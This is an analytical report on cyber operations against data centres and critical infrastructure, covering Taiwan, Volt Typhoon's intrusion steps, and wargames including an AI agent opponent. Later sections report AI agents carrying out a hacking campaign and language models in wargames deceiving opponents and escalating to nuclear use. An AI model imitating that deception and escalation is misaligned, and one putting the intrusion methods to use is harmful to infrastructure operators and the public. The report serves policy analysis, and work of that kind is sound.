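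The attackers also risked much less than a government in peacetime would. All three were already at war, so a strike on a data centre could only worsen an existing war, and even a modest benefit might justify that risk. Their decisions therefore provide almost no evidence of whether Beijing or Washington would strike first during a quarantine of Taiwan, when war might still be avoidable.

Russia did not use nuclear weapons after losing about a tenth of its data-centre capacity to foreign attacks, which offers a little reassurance. But Russian leaders had no reason to think that Yandex's ageing chips would decide the balance of power, and they had already endured months of attacks on refineries. Any increase in violence caused by the loss of the data centres would also be hard to detect, because Russian forces were already striking Kyiv almost around the clock.

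It was also soon clear who was responsible. Fire Point announced the Kaluga strike on social media, and Zelensky accepted responsibility for the Sasovo strike on the day it happened. If the cooling at both sites had failed without explanation, Russian investigators might have spent weeks ruling out faults, criminals and other countries. Because each side knew who had attacked it, Ukraine could retaliate quickly after Russia's attacks, and Russia understood what it was being punished for. Hackers would normally lose both advantages by hiding their identity.

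Finally, Ukraine could retaliate in kind because it had suitable targets within reach. An American president might have none, since China has few sites comparable to the largest American ones. A physical attack on China would also mean firing at the mainland of a nuclear power. The United States has never done this, whereas Ukraine was already doing it every week.

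## Intrusions between China, Taiwan and the United States

Iran, Russia and Ukraine struck data centres in wars that had already begun. China and the United States are at peace, but each accuses the other of keeping hidden access to computer systems that the accuser would need in a war. American officials think the Chinese intrusions are largely about Taiwan.

### Why Taiwan matters to AI

By a common estimate, Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Nearly all of them come from one company, TSMC, which manufactures the accelerators that Nvidia designs. TSMC has opened a plant in Arizona, but most of its advanced production is still in Taiwan.

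If a war stopped Taiwan's chip plants, existing data centres would keep running, but companies would struggle to build new ones. The United States would probably lose more AI capacity than China, because American export controls already limit the chips China can buy. A Chinese government that feared American AI might see some advantage in that, though Chinese manufacturers also buy large numbers of Taiwanese chips.

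China could stop chip production in Taiwan without damaging the plants, because a long quarantine of the island could leave them short of power. Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy. Much of its electricity comes from natural gas, which arrives by tanker, and the island usually stores less than two weeks' supply. Taiwan also relies on about 15 undersea cables for almost all its international data.

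Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and has never ruled out taking it by force. Taiwan's government rejects the claim, and its Ministry of National Defense, in *Enemy Threats and R.O.C. Armed Forces Preparedness* (2025), accuses Beijing of fostering a "false perception" that it has legal authority over the island. Washington acknowledges Beijing's position without endorsing it, sells Taiwan weapons, and is deliberately unclear about whether it would fight to defend the island.

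In March 2026, American intelligence agencies judged that China did not plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timeline for unification. They also thought Chinese officials saw an invasion as "extremely challenging" (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Intelligence*, 2026). China's foreign ministry replied that Taiwan was an internal affair (The Standard, *China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027, US intel report*, 2026).

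A year earlier, the Pentagon had projected that Beijing wanted to take Taiwan by force as early as 2027. The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) notes that the public version of the new assessment did not explain its reasoning, and that President Trump was then taking a softer tone towards China. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the change came from new intelligence.

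The agencies expected Beijing to keep working towards unification "short of conflict", which would still allow hacking and coast guard pressure. Taiwanese politics may make Beijing less patient. In local elections on 28 November 2026, the ruling Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing considers separatist, won 10 of the 22 top posts, up from five in 2022. Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, expects the result to improve the party's chances in the 2028 national elections.

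### What 2.63 million attempts a day measures

Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted 960,620,609 Chinese attempts to break into the island's critical infrastructure in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China intensifies Cyber-Attacks on Taiwan as Energy Sector Sees Tenfold Spike*. That averages 2.63 million a day, or about 30 a second, so nearly all of them must have been automated.

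The bureau's figure is good evidence of constant probing, but not of how many Taiwanese systems China could disrupt. Focus Taiwan's *China launched 2.63 million daily cyberattacks against Taiwan in 2025* (2026) points out that the bureau did not say how many attempts succeeded. A program that checks a hospital's network for 1,000 known weaknesses might add 1,000 to a count like this, while a spy who logs in with a stolen password might add one, or none if nobody notices.

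The Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, an academic dataset that counts whole operations, has 433 entries for two decades, fewer than the bureau records every 15 seconds.

The bureau's total was 6% higher than in 2024 and 112.5% higher than in 2023. Nearly all of the growth came in 2024, when the daily average doubled from about 1.24 million to 2.48 million. Chinese hackers may have doubled their efforts, but Taiwan could also have installed more sensors or started counting more kinds of activity.

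The bureau also found that more than half of the attempts aimed to exploit weaknesses in hardware or software, and that hackers used ransomware in at least 20 cases to try to disrupt major hospitals. FDD's *China Wants To Switch Off Taiwan’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, reports that the bureau found intensive attacks on the power grid's industrial control systems. These attacks matter more than the daily total because an intruder in a control system may be able to cause a blackout.

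The bureau also thinks China coordinates hacking with its armed forces. In 2025 China sent ships and aircraft towards Taiwan on 40 "joint combat readiness patrols", and cyberattacks intensified during 23 of them, according to TechRepublic's *China Launched 2.6M Daily Cyberattacks on Taiwan in 2025*. The bureau called this a deliberate attempt to compromise Taiwan's infrastructure.

The figures are weaker evidence than they seem. If the number of attacks were unrelated to the patrols and equally likely to be above or below its usual level, it would still be above that level during 23 or more of 40 patrols about 21% of the time. The pattern would be more convincing if the bureau counted only large increases.

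Attacks also peaked in May, around the first anniversary of President Lai Ching-te's inauguration, and rose in November, when his vice-president visited Europe. Beijing objected to both events, so it may use hacking to show displeasure as well as to prepare for war. But Taiwan has so many political events that almost any peak would fall near one, so the timing may be a coincidence.

### AI agents and chip companies

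In July 2026 Taiwan detected an attack on government agencies in which the hackers worked with AI agents. Ynetnews' *Taiwan confirms AI-driven attack after Israeli firm investigation* (2026), a Reuters report, says Taiwan's cyber security institute began issuing warnings on 20 July. The Ministry of Digital Affairs later said the agencies had dealt with the attack.

The day before the ministry's statement, the Israeli security company Dream had described a four-day attack by a team of AI agents. Dream said the agents extracted scores of officials' passwords, stole personnel records from the justice ministry and scanned the nuclear safety agency for weaknesses. It also said it had recovered their entire workspace, which would be unusually good evidence, but it would not share the data with Reuters.

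The ministry blamed an "overseas source" and did not name China, which was reasonable because a sophisticated attack no longer has to be the work of a state. It was also unclear why the nuclear safety agency was scanned. The scan might have been espionage aimed at the agency's inspection reports, or a saboteur's search for a route into a power station.

Hackers who target Taiwan's chip companies seem more interested in theft than sabotage. According to FDD, they want commercial secrets that would help China's own technology and defence industries. China also has a reason not to damage the plants, since it would presumably want them working if it ever controlled the island.

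In August 2018, malicious code accidentally stopped some of TSMC's production lines. Staff had installed software for a new machine without first scanning it, and a variant of WannaCry, a program that spreads by itself, infected the company's network. TSMC took about three days to recover fully. A deliberate attacker might do more lasting damage, but would first have to get past the defences TSMC has added since.

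### Cut cables

Ships have repeatedly cut Taiwan's undersea cables in suspicious circumstances. Within a week in February 2023, a Chinese fishing boat and then a Chinese freighter cut the two cables to the Matsu islands, which Taiwan governs. The islanders had to rely on a slow backup radio link for about 50 days. Taiwanese officials found no proof that either crew had acted on purpose.

In January 2025 Taiwan suspected a Hong Kong-owned cargo ship of damaging an international cable off its north coast. Bad weather stopped the coast guard from boarding, and the ship sailed on to South Korea. The following month the coast guard detained the *Hong Tai 58*, a Togolese-flagged ship with a Chinese crew, after it cut a cable to the Penghu islands. A Taiwanese court sentenced the captain to three years in prison.

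Anchors and fishing gear damage well over 100 cables a year around the world, mostly by accident, so some of Taiwan's cables would have been damaged even without sabotage. The conviction of one captain does not show that Beijing gave him orders.

Cutting a few cables would do little direct harm to chip production, but during a quarantine it could make it harder for Taiwan to communicate with its allies. It would also blur the distinction between hacking and bombing that helps limit escalation, since dragging an anchor across a cable is a use of physical force that a ship's crew can pass off as bad seamanship.

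### Rehearsing attacks on copied networks

In February 2026 a leak offered a rare look at how China may prepare its hackers. Malware had infected a Chinese software developer's computer and copied his files to an unprotected server. The files included source code and training material for Expedition Cloud, a platform built by CyberPeace, a company with extensive links to the Chinese government and armed forces.

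The Record's *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors' critical infrastructure* describes a platform where designers build replicas of foreign networks in sectors such as power and transport. A reconnaissance group maps a replica and looks for ways in, then an attack group uses the map to carry out an operation. The documents describe no role for defenders. The platform records every action so that analysts can replay an exercise and compare teams or methods.

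This could weaken one of the constraints that Borghard and Lonergan describe, the time it takes to tailor an attack to its target. Hackers who have practised on a copy of a network could move through the real one much faster. Allar Vallaots, of the Estonian centre that hosts NATO's cyber exercises, told The Record that the recordings could also help train AI to plan attacks, or even carry them out without human help.

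Independent experts had high confidence that the files were genuine. But the documents do not name the agency that commissioned the platform or show that anyone has used it for a real attack. They describe China's opponents in the "South China Sea and Indochina directions" and do not mention Taiwan. It would be surprising if Chinese forces rehearsed attacks on those opponents but not on Taiwan, but the leak does not prove that they have rehearsed both.

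### Volt Typhoon

The most important case for the United States is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group that breaks into American infrastructure. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the start of its intrusions on Guam and the American mainland to mid-2021. Guam, a US territory in the western Pacific, has air and naval bases that American forces would need in a war over Taiwan. In May 2023, Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

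In February 2024, the US cyber defence agency, CISA, issued *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI. It confirmed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had broken into networks mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. They had kept access to some of these networks for at least five years.

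Their method was patient:

1. They studied the organisation, its network and its key technical staff.
2. They got in through a weakness in a device connected to the internet, such as a firewall.
3. They obtained an administrator's password and used it to reach the server that controls employees' accounts.
4. They copied that server's database of scrambled passwords and probably cracked them on their own machines.
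5. They logged in as real employees and looked for a way into the systems that control machinery.

After that, the intruders did very little. They used the network's own tools, a technique known as "living off the land", which left almost no malicious code for defenders to find. They also came back for fresh passwords, and at one organisation they probably copied the password database from three servers over four years.

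This behaviour gave the agencies "high confidence" that Volt Typhoon was pre-positioning itself to disrupt physical equipment, rather than engaging in ordinary spying. The hackers took mostly passwords and information about the network, instead of the documents spies usually take, and then went quiet. In one confirmed case they had entered one control system and could have reached a second.

The agencies warned in the advisory that such access could let hackers manipulate the heating and cooling of server rooms. They did not report that anyone had tried this, and a utility's server room is tiny compared with an AI campus, but an attack on an AI data centre might well begin in the same way. Many smaller victims provide services to larger organisations or important locations, so an intruder at a local water company might be targeting one of its customers.

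The link to Taiwan is an inference from the advisory's reference to "a major crisis or conflict with the United States", since Taiwan is the most likely cause of one. Access to ports and to communications on Guam would be especially useful for delaying American forces on their way to Taiwan, but it would also be useful in a war that began in the South China Sea.

Efforts to expel Volt Typhoon have had limited success. In early 2024 the FBI disabled a network of hijacked routers that the group used to hide its location. The hackers then relied more on a method that Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen, calls Silent Train. They link several hijacked devices into a chain, use it for about four hours on average, and then take it apart. Kapko (2026) reports in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* that the hackers can build a new chain in under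 two minutes, so investigators have no fixed network to shut down.

Black Lotus Labs has warned hundreds of victims, including water and energy companies, defence contractors, universities and IT firms. Sources cited in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) say Energy Department facilities have also been affected. Getting into an office network is much easier than reaching the machinery and knowing how to break it, so these intrusions don't mean that China could shut down hundreds of organisations.

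When the United States found a rival inside its power and water systems and concluded that the rival was preparing for sabotage, it responded with public warnings, court orders and diplomacy rather than force. This is evidence that such a discovery need not lead to escalation, but it came in peacetime, when officials could spend months on their response.

### What Chinese officials said in Geneva

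In December 2024, American and Chinese officials discussed the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that the Chinese side had linked the intrusions to growing American support for Taiwan. *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure* (Paganini, 2025) identifies the official who drew this link as Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at China's foreign ministry.

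The newspaper's sources described the remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous" and said that most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission, according to Schneier on Security's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*. That is less definite than the headlines, which called the remarks an admission. SecurityWeek reports that the Americans concluded that China wanted to scare the United States away from involvement in a conflict over Taiwan.

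This is the best public evidence of a link between Volt Typhoon and Taiwan, but it comes from anonymous people on only one side of the meeting. An official might also hint at responsibility for something he did not order, because the threat would still be useful. Even so, a flat denial would have been easier, and the remarks fit what American investigators had already found.

### The seizures of August 2026

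On 26 August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized internet domains used by QTFY, another Chinese hacking group. The group worked for a company in Nanjing and had built two tools. QScan searched the internet for vulnerable devices, such as home routers and security cameras, and infected them automatically. QTRouter then sent attacks through the infected devices to hide the attacks' origin.

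The victims included NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Department of Energy and the US Senate. *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve* (Greig, 2026) reports that a US affidavit names China's Ministry of State Security and armed forces as the main users of the tools. The FBI said the company also sold stolen data and had customers outside the Chinese government.

Much of this looks like espionage. The targets also included power companies, but the announcement described no preparations for sabotage comparable to Volt Typhoon's. The case matters more for attribution, because the tools made attacks appear to come from other countries, and sometimes from the victim's own area. In a crisis, an investigator might trace an intrusion routed through QTRouter to an innocent country. Even one who traced it to the company would have to work out which customer had ordered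 it.

Seizing the domains disabled both tools, which could not run without them. Volt Typhoon's recovery after 2024 suggests that such disruptions may be temporary.

### China's accusations against the United States

China denies the American charges and makes similar ones against the United States. A day after the August seizures, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said the American announcement lacked evidence and that China "firmly opposes hacking". *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, sets out China's case in detail.

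The most serious accusation came in October 2025, when China's Ministry of State Security said it had "solid evidence" that the NSA had broken into the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's official time. Phone networks, power grids and financial markets need accurate clocks, so false time signals could disrupt several industries at once. According to the ministry, the NSA began stealing data from employees' phones in 2022, used stolen passwords to enter the centre's computers, and then tried to reach its high-precision timing system.

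Lin said that the NSA had pre-positioned itself there to be able to disrupt the centre, and that Washington had never responded to the charge. If the account is true, the operation closely resembles Volt Typhoon:

| | Volt Typhoon | National Time Service Center |
|---|---|---|
| Accuser | American agencies, with allied partners | China's Ministry of State Security |
| Alleged target | Communications, energy, transport and water | The source of China's official time |
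| Alleged purpose | Disruption in a crisis or war | Disruption in a future conflict |
| Evidence from others | Microsoft and Black Lotus Labs, both American | Little from outside China |
| Response of the accused | Public denial, but reported hints in Geneva | No direct answer, according to Beijing |

Intelligence agencies seldom confirm or deny their operations, so American silence does not show whether the accusation is true. But it is plausible, because American planners would have the same reason as Chinese ones to seek access before a war. The United States is also widely believed to have helped create Stuxnet, and the *New York Times* reported in 2019 that the country had placed malicious code in Russia's power grid.

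Chinese researchers also accuse American hackers of stealing AI secrets. An unnamed security expert told the *Global Times* that a group called NightEagle had targeted Chinese companies working on semiconductors, AI and large language models since 2023, and had read one victim's emails for nearly a year. The expert said the group began attacking organisations that used large models after China's AI industry began growing rapidly. The claim that the group is American is hard to check.

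China's figures warrant as much caution as Taiwan's. China says that the computer systems of the 2025 Asian Winter Games in Harbin faced more than 270,000 foreign cyberattacks. The Taiwanese bureau's count averages about that many every two and a half hours, and there is little in either figure to indicate how many attacks succeeded.

### How much the official reports prove

Government reports are most reliable on what intruders did inside a network. The Volt Typhoon advisory describes commands, files and stolen passwords in enough detail for other organisations to search for the same signs. Security companies would probably notice if a government had invented all of this.

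The hackers' purpose is harder to establish. "High confidence" is a judgement about the quality of the evidence and does not mean certainty. The hackers' behaviour strongly suggests that Beijing wanted the option of disrupting American infrastructure, but it does not show when Chinese leaders would use that option or whether they have decided this.

The accusers also stand to gain from their claims. Cyber agencies want funding, security companies want customers, Taiwan wants foreign support, and China wants to show that its accuser does the same things. Most outside support for each government's claims comes from companies in its own country or from its allies, because neither would let the other's investigators examine its networks. The Volt Typhoon findings are more credible because several organisations reached them from different data, but much of the evidence on both sides is secret.

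The reports also leave out intrusions that nobody has found. Black Lotus Labs warned that its list of victims was incomplete. Published cases may come mostly from organisations with good detection tools, or from governments that want to publicise them. China may look like the more active intruder partly because American companies publish more about what they find.

### Deterrence or preparation for attack

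If China and the United States have both pre-positioned themselves in each other's systems, each could in principle restrain the other. China might hope that an American president would hesitate to defend Taiwan if it meant losing water and electricity at home, and American access to Chinese systems might make Beijing hesitate too. Each side may instead intend to use its access at the start of a war to slow the enemy down. Ferren, Segal and Doshi, in *The Cyber Gap*, think China wants both leverage in peacetime and disruption in a conflict.

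A threat can deter only someone who knows about it. Volt Typhoon's hackers worked hard to stay hidden, deleting logs and constantly replacing their chains of hijacked devices, which looks more like preparation for an attack than deterrence. But a government can make a threat without revealing where its hackers are. If the Americans understood the remarks in Geneva correctly, Washington learned from them that it was vulnerable, but not which systems to clean.

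The targets fit both explanations. Cutting off communications on Guam would directly help Chinese forces in a war. Shutting down a small water company in the middle of the United States could frighten the public, but would do little for those forces unless the company supplied a military base. China has apparently not used its access for sabotage, but this does not show which explanation is right, since there has been no war in which to use it.

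A simple calculation shows why access intended as a deterrent could still tempt a government to strike. Suppose a Chinese commander has hidden access to American ports. If war is coming anyway, using it now is worth 10. If war could have been avoided, using it costs 20, because it might start one. Let p be the chance that war is coming anyway, and s the chance that the access would still work if he waited for the war to begin. He does better by acting now if

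10 · p · (1 − s) > 20 · (1 − p)

| Chance that the access survives until war (s) | Acting now pays if the chance of war (p) is above |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 |

With these invented numbers, a commander who is confident of keeping his access waits unless war is almost certain, while one who expects to lose it has a reason to act sooner. The same reasoning applies to an American commander with access to Chinese systems.

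The best time for defenders to remove intruders is therefore before a crisis, when p is low and losing access gives nobody a good reason to attack. In a crisis, expelling the hackers from one port at a time may convince them that they are about to lose access to the rest. Leaving them in place would also be dangerous, so defenders would do better to prepare quietly and remove them from as many systems as possible at once.

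Deterrence would also work badly if the two sides valued their own losses differently. Ferren, Segal and Doshi see a widening asymmetry, in which China can threaten systems the United States needs, while the United States lacks both adequate defences and a credible deterrent. Chinese officials, who believe the NSA has hacked their national time service, may feel less secure than this suggests. If each government thinks it is the more exposed, both will seek more access to the other's networks, and each intrusion discovered will seem to confirm that the other side is preparing for war.

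## Wargames and survey experiments

Nobody has seen a serious cyberattack during a military crisis between two nuclear powers, so researchers study how people respond to invented ones. Some describe an attack to members of the public and ask what the government should do. Others put officers, officials or students in the roles of ministers and give them a few hours to manage a crisis. By changing one detail at a time, researchers can find out which ones affect people's responses.

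### The weapon, the damage and the doubt

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider used a survey to test whether people react to the weapon or to the damage. Their survey is the main evidence for a firebreak between hacking and physical force. Slides by Schneider, published by NSI (2018), appear to describe the same experiment, in which Americans were presented with one of nine versions of an attack on a US power plant. The attacker used hacking, conventional weapons or a nuclear weapon, and each was paired with three possible effects, including economic damage and loss of life. The public was more reluctant to escalate after a hack even when the damage was the same, so the reluctance seemed to come from the weapon itself.

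Voters might put even less pressure on the government to retaliate for the loss of a data centre than for the loss of a power plant, because they would notice a power cut but few would notice that a company had lost a training run. Officials who expect AI to decide the balance of power might want to retaliate anyway, and a survey of the public cannot show what those officials would do.

*Responding to Uncertainty*, by the political scientists Hedgecock and Sukin, offers a different explanation for the public's reluctance. They concluded from a survey experiment that an attack's covertness affected public support for retaliation more than its type or effects did. By covertness they mean how certain the government is about who carried out the attack and how long it takes to find out.

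Some invented figures for public support for air strikes show how this could change the meaning of the earlier result:

| Type of attack | Culprit known at once | Culprit uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Bombing | 60% | 35% |
| Hacking | 55% | 30% |

In this example, the choice of weapon changes support by five percentage points, while doubt about the culprit changes it by 25. But people may assume that their government knows who dropped a bomb but not who sent a virus. If a survey doesn't say whether the culprit is known, it would then find 60% support after the bomb and 30% after the virus, and its designers might attribute the whole difference to the weapon.

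If much of the firebreak comes from doubt about who carried out the attack, it could weaken as soon as a president claims to be certain, even if the president is wrong.

People may also see hacking as a way to respond without escalating. When Jensen and Valeriano gave people a wide choice of responses to a military crisis, those who chose cyber options mostly did so to calm it. But the hacked government may not see it that way. Schneider's slides report no evidence from wargames that cyber operations are an effective signal. The victim has trouble connecting the effect to a deliberate act, and a signal that is easy to send is weak evidence of the sender's resolve. This is a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because its supporters expect a rival to recognise a small act of sabotage as a warning.

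### A nuclear crisis played 115 times

Most wargames are run only once or a few times, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the scenario from the personalities of the players. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, 2023) avoided this by running the same game with 115 teams and 580 players, in places including the US Naval War College, Norway, Argentina and Thailand. About 71% of the players were American, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience. About 15% were cyber experts and 16% were nuclear experts.

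Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country with an equally strong neighbour. In the first crisis, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and took over the region. In the second, it invaded and considered being the first to use nuclear weapons. The teams wrote a plan for each crisis, choosing from 16 actions. Nobody played the neighbour, and a team's first plan had no effect on the second crisis, so all the teams faced the same two problems.

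The researchers varied only what the teams learned about hacking. Some had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons, though nobody knew for how long. Some learned that the neighbour had the same weapon against them. With random assignment, this produced four groups:

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used the cyber weapon in the second crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
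|---|---|---|---|
| A cyber weapon only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| A cyber weapon and a vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| A vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

None of the teams with only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons, though many theorists would expect these teams to be the most dangerous, since they had a reason to use their weapons before losing control of them. In the first crisis, 60% of the players on these teams said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, as did 48% in the second. Some doubted that their weapons would work.

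Having a cyber weapon made teams bolder. In the second crisis, 43 teams planned to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Twenty planned to do so by hacking alone, 19 by combining hacking with other means, such as air strikes, and only four without hacking. One team wanted to hack the neighbour's nuclear command, destroy its nuclear weapons with conventional attacks, retake the lost territory and force a surrender.

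Schneider and her colleagues blame overconfidence. They described the cyber weapon and the vulnerability in nearly identical words, with the same warnings about uncertainty, but players tended to trust their own weapon and play down the enemy's. Just over 30% of the teams without a cyber weapon included one in their second plan anyway.

The figures for nuclear use come from only about ten teams (9% of at most 115 games). If half the teams had the cyber weapon and it made no difference, all ten nuclear attacks would come from that half about one time in 1,000, so luck is a poor explanation. The difference between 21% and 11% could easily be luck, though, since it amounts to about three teams. The difference in nuclear alerts during the first crisis is also uncertain, because with four equal groups, chance alone would produce a gap that large between the teams with and without a cyber weapon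 about one time in five.

### Delegating the decision to launch

Many of the vulnerable teams created a different danger by giving lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or by automating the launch, to make sure they could still retaliate. One team, which had both a cyber weapon and a vulnerability, told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful hack of the nuclear command system, and planned to tell the neighbour about this order.

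The team meant the order as a deterrent, but it would also have let a hack start a nuclear war without any further decision by the country's leaders. A commander could also have started one by mistaking a broken communications link for a hack, which is the kind of error Acton fears.

Teams that had both a weapon and a vulnerability provide a rough test of Healey and Jervis's theory that hacking is safer in calm times than in an acute crisis. In the first crisis, they used their cyber weapon about half as often as the teams that had only the weapon, which used it 45% of the time. Some evidently held back because they feared retaliation by the neighbour. In the second crisis, they no longer held back and used it slightly more often than the weapon-only teams. One team reasoned that its own nuclear command was probably already compromised, so it should hack the neighbour's to buy time. Fear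 therefore led to some pre-emptive hacking, but not to pre-emptive use of nuclear weapons.

Most nuclear command systems have backups, so a real cyber weapon is likely to be much less powerful than the one Schneider and colleagues used in their game. They chose a worst case so that if even this weapon had no effect on the players, the researchers could conclude that weaker ones wouldn't either.

Losing an AI data centre would not stop a country from launching its missiles, so hacking one should give the attacker less confidence than the hack in the game did. But a government could still become overconfident in the same way if it thought its rival's armed forces relied on a few large sites. It might hack those sites and send in aircraft at once, because its advantage could last only hours.

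### Members of Congress against an AI agent

On 21 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a Taiwan exercise for members of two congressional committees. A bipartisan group played the United States. Their opponent was an AI agent called Red Kraken, which the organisers had trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

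In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the crisis begins in the summer of 2027, when China holds its largest ever exercise around Taiwan and in effect quarantines the island. American intelligence also sees signs that China is preparing to hack the transport networks that US forces would need. China aims to delay those forces and put domestic political pressure on the American president.

Each side had a limited number of tokens to divide among ten "attack surfaces", meaning parts of the transport system that a hacker could target or methods of attacking it:

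| Traditional | Related to AI |
|---|---|
| Ports | Credential targeting, or stealing logins |
| Maritime awareness, or keeping track of ships | Misinformation |
| Freight rail | Sensor manipulation |
| Airports | Logistics optimisation |
| Roads | Prompt injection, or tricking an AI system into following malicious instructions |

A side won an attack surface if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The game had three moves:

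| Move | What the American team did | What Red Kraken did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spread its defences across transport and AI | Concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days, while trains and aircraft kept running |
| 2 | Protected the main transport hubs but left important commercial services exposed | Attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the IT companies that connect shippers, terminals and the government |
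| 3 | Continued to defend a wide range of targets | Attacked undefended AI logistics software, including the data it used to forecast demand and schedule cargo |

The rules help to explain why the American team struggled. If each side has 30 tokens and the defender puts three on every surface, an attacker that sees this can put six on each of five surfaces and win them all. The game is realistic in that real defenders have more to protect than an attacker needs to hit. But the concentrated attack succeeded largely because of the scoring, so its success is not evidence that China could close West Coast ports.

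A disruption of three to five days is at least plausible, since Maersk took longer than that to rebuild its computers after NotPetya. CSIS argues that even three days could matter, because congestion at a few terminals would spread to trucks, trains and warehouses while leaders tried to work out whether Beijing was sending a signal, preparing for war or starting one.

The exercise gives much less information about escalation. The lawmakers had to consider whether moving American forces would deter China or make the crisis worse, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*. Reporters had to leave before play began so that participants could speak freely. CSIS's account of the game covers how the lawmakers defended the country but not whether they would have retaliated with force. The account also lists escalation risk among the variables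 that future games should explore.

None of the ten attack surfaces was a data centre. The AI systems in the game were useful mainly for moving cargo, so losing them would have delayed an army without threatening America's lead in AI.

CSIS says the exercise demonstrated how effectively a trained agent can mimic Beijing. It did show that the agent, Red Kraken, could adapt, since it kept moving to whatever the Americans had left exposed. But nobody knows whether Chinese leaders would have made the same choices. Red Kraken learned partly from operations that Beijing chose to carry out and that somebody detected, so it may share the selection effect that distorts the historical record. CSIS also has an interest in the method, because it used the results to urge Congress to fund such games and to work with think tanks like itself.

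### Three American teams and a strait

The US Naval War College's Digital Straits series consisted of three games with more than 50 players. *Cyber & Innovation Policy Institute Holds Multilateral Undersea Infrastructure Wargame* (U.S. Naval War College, 2026) describes a game, apparently one of the three, held in Honolulu on 11 March. About 20 people, including Japanese and Australian allies, took part in the game, which dealt with undersea communications in the Indo-Pacific.

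Across the series, two of the three American teams kept their ships out of the Taiwan Strait because they feared escalation, while the third sent in a large number.

Either choice could have gone wrong. China might take an empty strait as a sign that the United States would not fight, while a crowded one would give ships more chances to collide or open fire. Because the teams disagreed, relying on a single game could mislead. Someone who had watched only the third team would have concluded that Americans respond boldly. Even two cautious teams out of three is weak evidence of what a typical team would do, since that result is statistically compatible with a true share of cautious teams anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

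Studies with more games provide slightly stronger evidence. *Lights Out*, by Cancian and Heginbotham, drew on 26 wargames of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. It concluded that any blockade creates pressures to escalate that are difficult to contain and could lead to a large war. Because the games studied a physical blockade, the danger it describes would exist even without cyberattacks.

Graduate students at George Mason University played a similar crisis in 2026. The Schar Strategic Gaming Project's *Crisis Simulation* describes teams representing Taiwan, Japan, the United States and China in a scenario that moved from a quarantine to a direct attack. Overconfidence on the Chinese team set off a cycle of escalation, which resembles what Schneider and colleagues found among teams with a cyber weapon. The players' reasons are more informative than the attack itself, which is not evidence that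 a real crisis would escalate because the organisers had designed the scenario to end that way.

DiMolfetta (2026) reported in October, in *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn*, that the organisers of another exercise wanted Washington to prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and put pressure on Taipei without setting off open conflict. An attacker with that aim has a reason to avoid the targets most likely to cause escalation, but it could misjudge which targets those are, particularly if the other side has never said how it would respond to the loss of a data centre.

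### When language models play the leaders

Red Kraken only had to choose where to hack. In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models, all now obsolete, in charge of entire simulated nations. All five escalated to some extent, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

Newer models have not been more peaceful. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. The models tried to deceive each other and reasoned at length about what their opponent believed. They sometimes reduced the violence, but they never gave in or withdrew.

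Only 9% of the human teams in Schneider and colleagues' second crisis used nuclear weapons. The models and the human teams played games with different rules and scenarios, so the difference in their results does not measure how much more aggressive the models are than people. But it is large enough to make language models doubtful stand-ins for human leaders. A model may have learned from novels and strategy books that a crisis is supposed to build to a climax, and it has no family who could be killed in a nuclear strike.

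If the AI agent playing Beijing in an exercise like the one at CSIS takes more risks than China's leaders would, American officials who practise against it may learn to expect attacks that Beijing would not make. Training the agent on real operations may reduce this problem, but someone would have to compare its decisions with those Chinese leaders made in earlier crises.

### Players who go home afterwards

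Human players in a wargame don't face the consequences of their decisions. They lose no one if the game ends in missile strikes, and they don't have to explain themselves to voters. This could make them reckless, or it could make them unusually calm because they are rested and in no danger.

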